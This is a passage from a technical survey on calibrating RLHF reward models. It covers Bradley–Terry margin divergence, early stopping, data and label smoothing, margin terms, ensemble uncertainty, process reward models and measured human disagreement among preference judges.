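Losses keep the scores of strong responses finite, and wins do the same for weak ones. If each response has won and lost at least once, that is enough to keep all scores finite with three responses, but it may not be with four. For example, A and B may have each beaten the other, and so may C and D, while A and B have won every comparison with C and D. All four then have wins and losses, but the score gap between the two pairs is still infinite.

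*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Ernst Zermelo with the same result in 1929 and points out that nobody can check the condition before seeing the results of the comparisons. The condition is more likely to hold when there are many comparisons and the items are close in strength.

Ordinary preference data fail this condition. When two responses are compared only once, one has no losses and the other has no wins. A ranking by one labeller also fails, however long it is, because the top response never loses. Statisticians can get finite scores by altering the data, as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) does with the table of wins and losses. For example, adding half a win to each side of a single comparison changes 1–0 to 1.5–0.5 and gives the winner a 0.75 probability of being preferred.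 But that probability depends on how much is added, which the data don't determine.

### Shared parameters in a neural network

Ford's condition assumes that each item has its own score, free to move independently. A reward model calculates every score with the same network. If h is the network's internal state at the end of a response, known as its representation, and w is the set of output weights, then

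margin = w · (h_preferred − h_rejected).

The judgement on one pair therefore affects the margin on similar pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts with one judged pair each, and the longer response won 70 times. If the network could detect only which response was longer, it would learn a margin of 0.85 in favour of the longer one, which corresponds to a 0.70 probability of winning, even though each pair was judged only once. The 30 pairs that the shorter response won would count as evidence against longer responses in general.

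A large network can detect much more than length, and it may also find features that explain the exceptions. Once it puts every training pair in the judge's order, doubling w doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite weights minimize the loss. Logistic regression is known to fail this way on separable data, meaning data that some choice of weights classifies perfectly. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan use results about separable data to find which Bradley–Terry probabilities reach 0 or 1.

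Changing the loss from pairs to classes doesn't remove the cause of overconfidence, because multiclass training diverges in the same way. A one-hot label assigns probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others, which the softmax reaches only when the gaps between scores are infinite. If the animal classifier ranks the correct label first on every training photograph, it can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores. A win/lose classifier has the same problem with a response that appears in only one comparison.

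Nearly everyone would call a clear photograph of a cat a cat, so a classifier is right to give that label a probability close to 1, and overconfidence becomes a problem only on new photographs. But judges often disagree about which of two responses is better, so a probability close to 1 can be wrong even for a pair in the training data.

### Deterministic preferences and stopping early

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows what an infinite margin would do to the language model. In theory, the optimal model under the usual penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and τ = 1. If judges prefer the first response 80% of the time, the correct margin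 is 1.39, and the second response keeps a probability of 20%. A margin of 8 would leave it with 0.03%. An infinite margin would reduce it to zero for any value of τ, so the penalty would have no effect.

Pairwise training can become overconfident even when the true preference isn't unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% in a small sample. At that rate, three judges would all agree 52% of the time.

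They think that separate reward models mostly avoid the problem because training stops well short of the infinite optimum, which leaves the model underfit. Direct preference optimisation lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. An underfit model can still be overconfident, since even a margin of 5 gives a pair probability of 99.3%.

Their alternative, IPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that has a finite target, so exceeding the target raises the loss. If judges prefer one response to the other with probability p, the fitted gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the language model, relative to the starting model, is (p − 0.5)/τ. This gap is bounded, but it isn't a log-odds, so applying σ to it would not give p. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that many policies usually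 fit the pairs equally well, in which case IPO's penalty fails too.

### Reusing responses from one ranking

The amount of training that causes overfitting depends on how often the network sees each response. In an early case, described in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. When the developers shuffled the resulting pairs into one dataset, "a single pass over the dataset caused the reward model to overfit."

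The paper attributes the overfitting to correlation between comparisons from the same ranking. Each response in a ranking of K responses appears in K − 1 pairs, so a shuffled dataset can use it for K − 1 separate updates, which is three when K = 4 and eight when K = 9. The model tended to overfit after one epoch (one pass through the data), and training on the shuffled pairs amounted to several passes within an epoch.

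The developers instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. The network then processed each response once, and all of that response's comparisons contributed to a single update. The paper reports much better accuracy and log loss on validation data, so overfitting had made the ranking of responses worse as well as distorting the margins. With batching, the margins that minimise the loss are still infinite, because the top response still wins every comparison, but training has fewer chances to push the scores in the same direction.

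### Replacing labels with the model's own predictions

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) try to explain why reward models get worse after one epoch. They begin with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first and second options 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. The third option has a 0.27 probability of winning that comparison. If it wins, full training would give it an infinite lead and make it appear the best option, although it is tied for worst.

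They prove that for any fixed number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which full training gives an arbitrarily large expected loss with probability at least 0.09. In their construction, the rare pair appears once on average. It appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and the worse option wins 27% of those single comparisons, so the only comparison of that pair is misleading about 10% of the time.

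Stopping early avoids this failure. Zhu and colleagues show that after one training step from equal scores, the difference between two options' scores is proportional to the difference between their balances of wins minus losses. In the example, the first option might have 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of +461. The third has a balance of +1, so its score has barely moved. But early stopping only limits the margins and doesn't make them the right size, because the balances depend on how often judges compared each option and the step size sets the scale.

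Their proposed method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each epoch, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability.

With β = 0.7, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.60 give a new label of 0.72. The best margin for that pair is then 0.94 instead of infinity. If the step sizes suit the data, the scores of frequently compared options fit the observed win shares before their labels change much. For rarely compared pairs, the labels move towards 0.5 first, and the margins stay small.

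The balance is temporary. In the equations Zhu and colleagues use to analyse the method, the label and margin for a pair with mixed results stop changing only when the label is 0.5 and the margin is zero. Even well-estimated preferences would eventually fade, so the method still needs a good stopping point.

The experiments on data smoothing used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, each drawn at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Test loss began to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with data smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off. Language models trained on the smoothed reward also kept improving for longer, as scored by the 6-billion-parameter model. The set-up also returned to the best checkpoint on validation data at the end of each epoch, which may explain some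 of the steadiness. The experiments measured losses and rewards, not calibration errors, although the log loss does penalise misplaced confidence.

### Wrong labels and label smoothing

Random mistakes in the labels can have a similar effect. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs. For reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, accuracy stayed at 93–95% of its peak. In the case they report, the pair probabilities moved closer to 0.5 and the ECE on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

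The arithmetic is simple. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, a preference with probability p appears in the data with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With ε = 0.3, even a unanimous preference looks like 70%, and a 70% preference looks like 58%. The flipped labels also contradict the patterns the network has learned from similar pairs, so large margins increase the loss. For an overconfident model this is an improvement, though an accidental one. With 45% of the labels flipped, a unanimous preference would look like 55%, and a model that matched the data would be very underconfident. Shen and colleagues note that when 50% are flipped, the probabilities collapse to about 0.5.

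Label smoothing does deliberately what the flipped labels did by chance. The developer replaces the target of 1 with 1 − α, and the loss for a pair becomes

−(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + αm.

*GRAM* (2025), which trains a reward model to read both responses and name the better one, derives the right-hand form. It is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the margin. With α = 0.1, the loss for a pair judged once is lowest at a probability of 0.9, or a margin of 2.20. Beyond that point the gradient changes sign, so training reduces the margin.

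In a multiclass classifier, smoothing mixes the one-hot label with equal probabilities for all the classes. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes this as encouraging the model to be less confident on every example. That is also its weakness as a way to calibrate preferences. The smoothed pairwise loss equals the average loss when a fraction α of the labels is flipped, so with α = 0.1, a real 70% preference that the network could have learned from similar pairs becomes 66%. A pair judged once gets a target of 0.9 whether other judges would agree with the label 99% or 60% of the time.

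### Margin terms

Some datasets include ratings, and developers can use the difference k between two responses' ratings as an extra training signal. One version of the loss, −log σ(m − k), subtracts k from m, so the preferred response needs a larger lead before the gradient becomes small. Another, −k log σ(m), uses k as a weight, so clear preferences have more influence on training. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for terms that vary from pair to pair, because a model that ignores how far apart two responses are can overfit, especially on noisy data.

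Both losses still fall as m grows, so neither version limits the margin. Both versions also change what σ(m) means. Suppose judges split 70–30 in favour of A and every label carries k = 1. The first version's loss is lowest at m = 1.43, which gives A a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.70. In the second version, if 70 judges slightly prefer A (k = 1) and 30 strongly prefer B (k = 3), the weighted totals are 70 and 90, so the model gives A a 44% chance even though most judges chose it. Such a score may be a better guide to quality, but it no longer estimates how often judges prefer A.

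*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two small language models, each trained on 80,000 pairs. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training loss | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 72.25% | 75.24% |
| Margin term inside the loss | 71.23% | 74.15% |
| Margin term as a weight | 72.53% | 74.84% |
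| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 69.95% | 74.39% |

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, margin terms brought no consistent gain, and label smoothing lowered average accuracy for both models. GRAM's developers, by contrast, call label smoothing critical to training their reward models. Their model has a different design and an extra stage of pre-training on comparisons, so the two findings can both be right. The OPRM experiments had found small improvements from a margin term. Most of the gaps in the table are around a point or less and could come from the random seed or noisy ratings. Xie and colleagues scored only accuracy, so their results don't show whether label smoothing improved the pair probabilities, though they acknowledge that it can help calibration.

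### The distance between two representations

The main subject of Xie and colleagues is a different influence on training. The push on the two scores depends only on the current pair probability, but how far the network's parameters move also depends on the two representations. For the output weights, the size of the gradient is exactly

(1 − σ(m)) × ‖h_preferred − h_rejected‖,

where the second factor is the distance between the representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form, assuming that the network responds smoothly to changes in its parameters. They then grouped pairs with nearly equal prediction errors and found that the gradient still grew with distance.

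The effect on the margin is stronger, because the distance enters a second time when the new weights produce the scores. If two pairs start with a margin of zero and have distances of 1 and 4, one update to the output weights with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the first margin to 0.05 and the second to 0.80. The pair probabilities are now 0.51 and 0.69, although each pair has had only one judgement. A reward model could therefore become confident about responses that look very different and remain unsure about two programs that differ by one fatal bug, regardless of how much the judges agree.

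Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its distance and multiplies the result by a running average of the distances. It raised average accuracy to 73.57% for the Gemma model and 76.96% for the Llama model. The largest gains, 5.3 and 5.2 percentage points, were on reasoning questions, whose pairs tend to be close together. Over five random seeds with half the data, the average gain was 1.46 points, with a reported error of 0.61. NormBT also raised the label-smoothed Gemma model from 69.95% to 73.46%, which suggests that smoothing had mainly weakened the already small updates for close pairs.

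Xie and colleagues contrast NormBT with batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which restrains extreme scores across a batch. BSR left the Gemma model's average accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.23%. It addresses score growth more directly than NormBT does, but accuracy does not measure whether the margins became more realistic.

It is equally unclear whether NormBT improves confidence. Two responses can be close together because one contains a subtle mistake or because they are near-duplicates, and the label carries much information only in the first case. Xie and colleagues trained on curated data without equally rated pairs, and they warn that the method could amplify noise on other data. If judges would choose between near-duplicates at random, the pair probability should stay at 0.5, but NormBT's larger updates would move it away.

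## Measured calibration of trained reward models

Most published measurements of trained reward models show smaller calibration errors than the Bradley–Terry loss might be expected to produce, and one early study found slight underconfidence. The loss sets no upper limit on the margin of a pair that judges have compared only once, which could make a model badly overconfident. Short training is probably part of the reason the measured errors are smaller, since the models in the two largest studies below were generally trained for only one pass through their data.

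### Anthropic's preference models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models, called preference models, that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

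For the calibration test, Bai and colleagues held out 35% of the data instead of their usual 5%. They plotted the reward model's accuracy against the margin m, alongside σ(m), the accuracy a calibrated model would have at that margin. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they picked the preferred response a little more often than their margins implied. The results were published as curves without ECE values, which makes them hard to compare with later figures.

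Bai and colleagues cared about calibration because they used the scores as rewards. If the scores are calibrated, a gain in reward predicts how often people will prefer the new language model to the old one. They limited this claim to responses like those in the training data, with scores in the range they tested.

Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell on pairs in which both responses scored highly. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contain few of them, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model too, because a small difference in scores predicts low accuracy. The fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to support their later claim that their models become less calibrated at higher scores.

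Good calibration on held-out data did not prevent confident mistakes elsewhere. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest model was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer explained US presidential elections with several subtle errors. Anthropic researchers had written that answer, whereas every response in the training data came from a language model.

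### Disagreement within an ensemble

A pair probability doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, so developers often estimate it by training an ensemble of reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Gleave and Irving (2022) tried this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Their reward models started from the same language model but had different initial weights in the final layer and different random resamples of the training data.

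The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement between its members correlated only weakly with its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from the same language model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation and applies it to an experiment by Bai and colleagues. That experiment used one reward model to train a language model and a second, trained on separate preference data, to check the outcome. Both reward models came from base models with the same pre-training data, so they may have shared mistakes that the check could not detect.

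The workshop paper *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards to the responses of a language model trained to earn high rewards.

Disagreement about scores can be misleading in another way. Suppose an ensemble has two members, which score responses A and B as follows.

| Ensemble member | Score of A | Score of B | Margin | A beats B |
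|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | −5 | −6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| First, after centring | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second, after centring | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |

In the first two rows, the members' scores for each response differ by 10 points, but their margins are identical. The scores differ only by an offset, which does not affect the pair probability. A developer who looked only at the scores for A would conclude that the ensemble provided almost no information about it.

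*RewardUQ* deals with this by adding a penalty to the training loss of its ensembles, following Eisenstein and colleagues. For each pair, the penalty is proportional to

(r_preferred + r_rejected)².

The two scores add up to 9 for the first member and −11 for the second. Subtracting 4.5 from each of the first member's scores and adding 5.5 to each of the second's brings both sums to zero, as in the last two rows, without changing the Bradley–Terry loss.

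One drawback of centring is that its penalty can pull margins towards zero when a response appears in several pairs. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the scores in all three pairs can sum to zero only if every score, and so every margin, is zero. RewardUQ calls centring a crucial step, although the best settings found in its search left centring off for three of the ten base models in one type of ensemble.

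### From score intervals to bounds on a pair probability

RewardUQ's interval around each score is the score plus or minus a multiple of its estimated uncertainty. For an ensemble, the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the members' scores. The bounds on the pair probability come from the largest and smallest margins that the two intervals allow:

upper bound = σ(highest r_A − lowest r_B), and lower bound = σ(lowest r_A − highest r_B).

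Suppose A scores 1.5 ± 0.3 and B scores 0.5 ± 0.2. The margin is then between 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, so A's chance of winning is between 0.62 and 0.82.

For the uncentred two-member ensemble, the standard deviation is 7.1 for each response. RewardUQ multiplies it by 2 for this kind of ensemble, which gives intervals of about −14 to 14 for A and −15 to 13 for B. These make the bounds on the pair probability almost 0 and 1, although the probability is 0.73 under both members. After centring, the standard deviations are zero and both bounds are 0.73.

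The bounds can still be too wide after centring, because they combine the best case for one response with the worst case for the other. If two identical responses each have a score of 0 ± 0.25, the formula gives bounds of 0.38 and 0.62, even though their pair probability has to be 0.5. Calculating the margin for each ensemble member and measuring how much the margins vary would avoid this problem. Each member gives identical responses the same score, so every margin would be zero.

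Bounds of 0 and 1 on the preference probability always pass RewardUQ's calibration test, even though they give no information about the pair. RewardUQ therefore also measures how often the two responses' score intervals don't overlap, and checks whether the model's prediction is right when they don't.

RewardUQ models all variation in the judgements with the Bradley–Terry formula. Some other methods add Gaussian noise to each reward, which moves the pair probability towards 0.5. With a margin of 1 between the rewards and noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each, the probability falls from 0.73 to just under 0.68.

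### RewardUQ's measurements

RewardUQ compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that all read the internal state of one unchanged language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added throughout the language model
- a model trained by direct preference optimisation, run 20 times with random parts of its final internal state switched off
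- a single linear output layer with a probability distribution over its weights

RewardUQ started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models were Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. RewardUQ trained on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, entering each pair in both orders. It repeated the training with two other datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

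The four methods were similarly calibrated. On the two models that the paper examines in detail, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the ECE was below 0.1 for all four methods and the error of the bounds was below 0.01. Across all the experiments, the ECE was typically below 0.1 and the error of the bounds typically below 0.04. The error of the bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which the developers interpret as a sign of overfitting.

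These figures describe models chosen partly for calibration. When choosing settings such as the learning rate, the developers first applied limits of 0.05 on the ECE and 0.01 on the error of the bounds, using about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. The final test used different data, so the result isn't circular, but choosing settings by accuracy alone might give a higher ECE. Shen and colleagues, for example, had measured an ECE of 0.183 on RewardBench for a reward model trained on unaltered UltraFeedback labels. The two studies also differ in base models and training settings, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

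RewardUQ's remarks about model size seem to conflict because they refer to two kinds of overconfidence. The paper describes smaller models as slightly overconfident when they are certain, which refers to pair probabilities. Most of these models' predictions were close to 0.5, and the few that were far from it were a little too extreme. The paper also attributes diminishing returns from size to the "higher overconfidence of larger models", which refers to score intervals that do not overlap when the prediction is wrong.

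The ranking score behind the second remark makes confident errors more costly as accuracy rises. If a is the accuracy, the score subtracts

(share of all pairs that are confident errors) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

If 5% of all pairs are confident errors, the deduction is 0.11 at 70% accuracy and 0.18 at 90%. As models grew, the share of pairs that were confident errors fell, but more slowly than the share that were confident correct predictions rose. Larger models may therefore be confident in a larger share of their remaining errors, but this does not show that their pair probabilities are more overconfident.

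### Reward models as four-way classifiers

Thies and colleagues tested calibration on top choices instead of pairs, using RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and one is correct. They included every reward model on the benchmark's leaderboard that was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and converted each model's four scores per prompt into top-1 probabilities. They left out the "Ties" category because its prompts can have several correct answers.

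The formula in the paper's appendix divides each score by the sum of the four scores, which is correct only if "score" means the exponential of the reward model's output. Dividing raw outputs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 by their sum would give "probabilities" of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and adding a constant to all four outputs would change these values. The softmax of the same outputs is 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Elsewhere, the paper describes exponentiating scores for the Plackett–Luce model, so the appendix may just use different notation.

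The ECE on RewardBench 2 pools the predictions for all four responses, which makes it smaller than an ECE based only on the top-scoring response. Suppose a model always gives its top-scoring response a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally, but that response is correct only 70% of the time. Its probability is too high by 0.20, and the other three are too low by 0.20 in total. The errors add up to 0.40, so the average over four predictions is 0.10. The same overconfidence on pairs would give an ECE of 0.20, so low values on RewardBench 2 and in RewardUQ are not directly comparable.

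Thies and colleagues charted the expected calibration error (ECE) of only the ten best-calibrated models, so the chart does not show how well calibrated a typical model is. They found that well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, but even that correlation was far enough from perfect that some models could do well on one measure and not the other.

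Some correlation between accuracy and calibration is expected from the arithmetic. If two models have an average confidence of 0.9 and accuracies of 70% and 85%, their confidence is too high by 0.20 and 0.05. The second model looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. It may be no better at giving lower confidence to doubtful answers.

The correlation between calibration and accuracy was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a model can spot off-topic responses. It was weakest for Math and for Precise Instruction Following, where responses have to satisfy checkable constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because responses can be partly safe or partly relevant, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong. These correlations don't establish that reward models are better calibrated on safety questions than on mathematics.

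### Process reward models

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer for applications that need a probability from a reward score, such as blocking unsafe responses. To fit this layer, a developer has to decide which outcome the probability refers to, because preference pairs don't define one for a single response.

Process reward models have a more natural calibration target, which doesn't involve a second response. These models score a partly finished solution after each reasoning step, usually in mathematics, and are trained on labels for each step. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) interpret the score as the probability that a language model continuing from that point will reach the correct final answer. They estimate the true probability by having the language model finish the solution many times and calculating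 the fraction of correct answers. If 30% of the attempts succeed, a calibrated score is 0.3.

The probability that a partial solution leads to a correct answer depends on which language model finishes it. A large model might succeed 90% of the time from a point where a small one succeeds 20% of the time. The process reward model receives only the problem and the steps so far, so if both models wrote the same steps, it would give them the same score, which could not be right for both.

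Park and colleagues tested a leading open process reward model on solutions by six language models. The table shows the ECE for three of these models on MATH500, which resembles the reward model's training data, and on harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME math competitions.

| Language model | MATH500, original | MATH500, recalibrated | AIME, original | AIME, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
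| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the original error was overestimation, which accounted for 97% of the squared error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. Park and colleagues say that the problem is worse for weaker language models and harder questions. The MATH500 figures fit the claim about weaker models, but on AIME the largest error belongs to R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most problems of the six. The scores may also partly reflect whether the steps so far are correct rather than whether the model will finish the problem.

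Park and colleagues recalibrated the scores by retraining the final layer on solutions to 500 other problems to give low, middle and high estimates of the success rate. This worked better overall than temperature scaling, which cannot adjust for the type of question. A model that always predicted failure should come close to the ECE of 0.004, because Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems.

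### What a benchmark label can show about confidence

Park and colleagues could compare each score with a success rate from repeated attempts. A preference benchmark usually has one verdict per pair, so it can measure only how often the reward model agrees with the verdicts across many pairs. This agreement rate is a useful test when one response is verifiably correct.

The same test can be misleading when the better response is a matter of opinion. Suppose that, for each pair, 75% of judges would prefer the benchmark's chosen response. A reward model that gives this response a probability of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated to the judges, but it agrees with the benchmark every time, so its ECE on the benchmark is 0.25. A model that gives 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.01, although its probabilities are 0.24 higher than the share of judges who prefer the response.

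Measured calibration also depends on which pairs are tested. Suppose a reward model has a confidence of 0.7 on every pair and is right on 80% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70% and it looks perfectly calibrated, but if 90% of the pairs are easy, its accuracy is 78% and it looks underconfident. Fitting a correction to part of a benchmark adapts the model to that benchmark's mix of pairs, which is one reason for caution about the ECE of 2.76% that Peng and colleagues report for WildReward.

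A single verdict also cannot show whether a probability of 0.7 is right for a particular pair. With a process reward model, researchers can complete the same partial solution many times and compare the model's probability with how often the completions are correct. The closest equivalent for a preference pair is to ask many judges to compare the same two responses.

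## Human disagreement as the standard for pair probabilities

When many judges compare the same two responses, a response's vote share is the fraction of judges who prefer it. If vote share is the standard for the pair probability, 0.7 should mean that 70% of judges prefer the first response. But 0.7 could also mean that one judge would pick the first response 70% of the time, or that there is a 70% chance that the first response is objectively better, for example because it contains the correct answer.

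With one label per pair, a developer can't tell these meanings apart. A reward model that always outputs 0.7 is calibrated in every row of the table below, and only further judgements on the same pairs would distinguish the rows.

| Why A wins 70% of comparisons | Same judge repeats the choice | Two judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Seven judges in ten always prefer A, and three always prefer B | 100% | 58% |
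| Every judge wavers and picks A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| A is correct in 70% of similar pairs, and judges can always tell | 100% | 100% |

If the same judge would choose differently on different occasions, no model can improve on a predicted probability of 0.7. If each judge has fixed tastes, a model given the judge's identity could be more certain. If one answer is correct, a model able to check it could also be more certain.

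People sometimes change their minds about which of two responses they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how people want language models to use memory, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. A judge with an 80% chance of picking their usual favourite on every pair would repeat their choice equally often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Participants repeated their preference 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", although with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

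*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes separating the variation in judgements that comes from judges contradicting themselves from the variation that comes from consistent judges disagreeing with each other. To estimate both, a developer needs several people to judge each pair and repeated judgements from the same people.

### How often judges disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several judges per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the difference between a person's two ratings serves as their preference. The paper called a pair diverging if judges preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

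They then read samples of these pairs to find out why judges disagreed, allowing several causes per pair. Length contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts did so in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which judges can miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste, not mistakes by judges. That is plausible, but nobody asked the judges to repeat their choices, so some of the disagreement may come from individual judges being inconsistent.

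Small panels make agreement hard to measure. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, 63% of judges sided with the majority in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. Judges choosing at random would average 69% on a panel of four and 75% on a panel of three, because small panels often lean one way by chance. The MultiPref figure is below even the chance level, probably because of how the calculation handled ties. Cohen's kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

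Vote shares may also depend on who votes. In MultiPref, two screened experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these pairs, the experts chose one response and the crowdworkers chose the other. A probability of 0.5 for such a pair would match the combined vote but not the opinion of either group.

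However, this doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers have different tastes. Suppose all four judges came from one population in which 82% preferred the same response. Leaving ties aside, the two pairs of judges would still reach opposite unanimous verdicts on about 9% of the comparisons that Jha's method would select.

### Whether margins follow vote shares

If a developer trains on every vote, the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair with a 7–3 split is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.7. But developers usually reduce the votes to a single majority label first. A model calibrated on majority labels predicts how a panel would decide rather than how one person would vote. If 70% of the population prefers A, a panel of three will choose A 78% of the time, a panel of five 84% and a panel of nine 90%.

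Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using either majority labels or all the votes. On MultiPref pairs where judges agreed, models trained on majority labels gave the preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for those trained on all the votes. Training on all the votes made the models less confident but no better at identifying controversial pairs.

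Zhang and colleagues tested this by checking whether diverging pairs had smaller margins than pairs on which judges agreed. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair on which judges agreed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 across the two datasets and both kinds of label. A much larger Skywork reward model scored 0.49 on MultiPref.

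The test measures how well margins detect controversy, which differs slightly from calibration to vote shares. A 3–1 split can count as diverging, although the right pair probability may be around 0.75. Diverging pairs must also include at least one strong preference, which probably selects for pairs whose responses differ a lot. Even so, a reward model whose margins followed vote shares closely should have scored above 0.5.

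A multiclass model trained on HelpSteer2 did better. It predicted how judges' ratings of a single response would be spread over the five possible values. Zhang and colleagues multiplied its probabilities for ratings of 1 and 5 to estimate how divisive the response was, which gave an AUROC of 0.65. The model predicted preferences with 65.9% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for Bradley–Terry trained on majority labels.

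They also trained a model that predicts the mean and variance of each response's reward. It matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy and had an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends this type of model and compares it with Bradley–Terry models trained on vote shares and on majority labels.

### Preference strength

A vote share measures how many judges prefer a response, but not how strongly they prefer it. Nine judges in ten might prefer one response only slightly, while a 6–4 split on another pair might include strong preferences on both sides. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) define preference strength as the difference in utility between two responses. They try to learn it from indirect signs, such as how quickly an annotator chose, because people often decide faster when their preference is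 stronger.

Some annotators are faster than others on every pair, so ResponseRank compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's judgements. Suppose an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, and the margins in favour of their choices are m₁ and m₂. The method applies the Plackett–Luce loss to a ranking of m₁, then m₂, then a fixed value of 0:

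loss = −log [e^(m₁) / (e^(m₁) + e^(m₂) + 1)] − log [e^(m₂) / (e^(m₂) + 1)].

The second term is the Bradley–Terry loss for the slower choice. The first term falls as m₁ rises above both m₂ and 0, so training favours a larger margin for the faster choice. If a group contains only one comparison, the whole loss reduces to Bradley–Terry.

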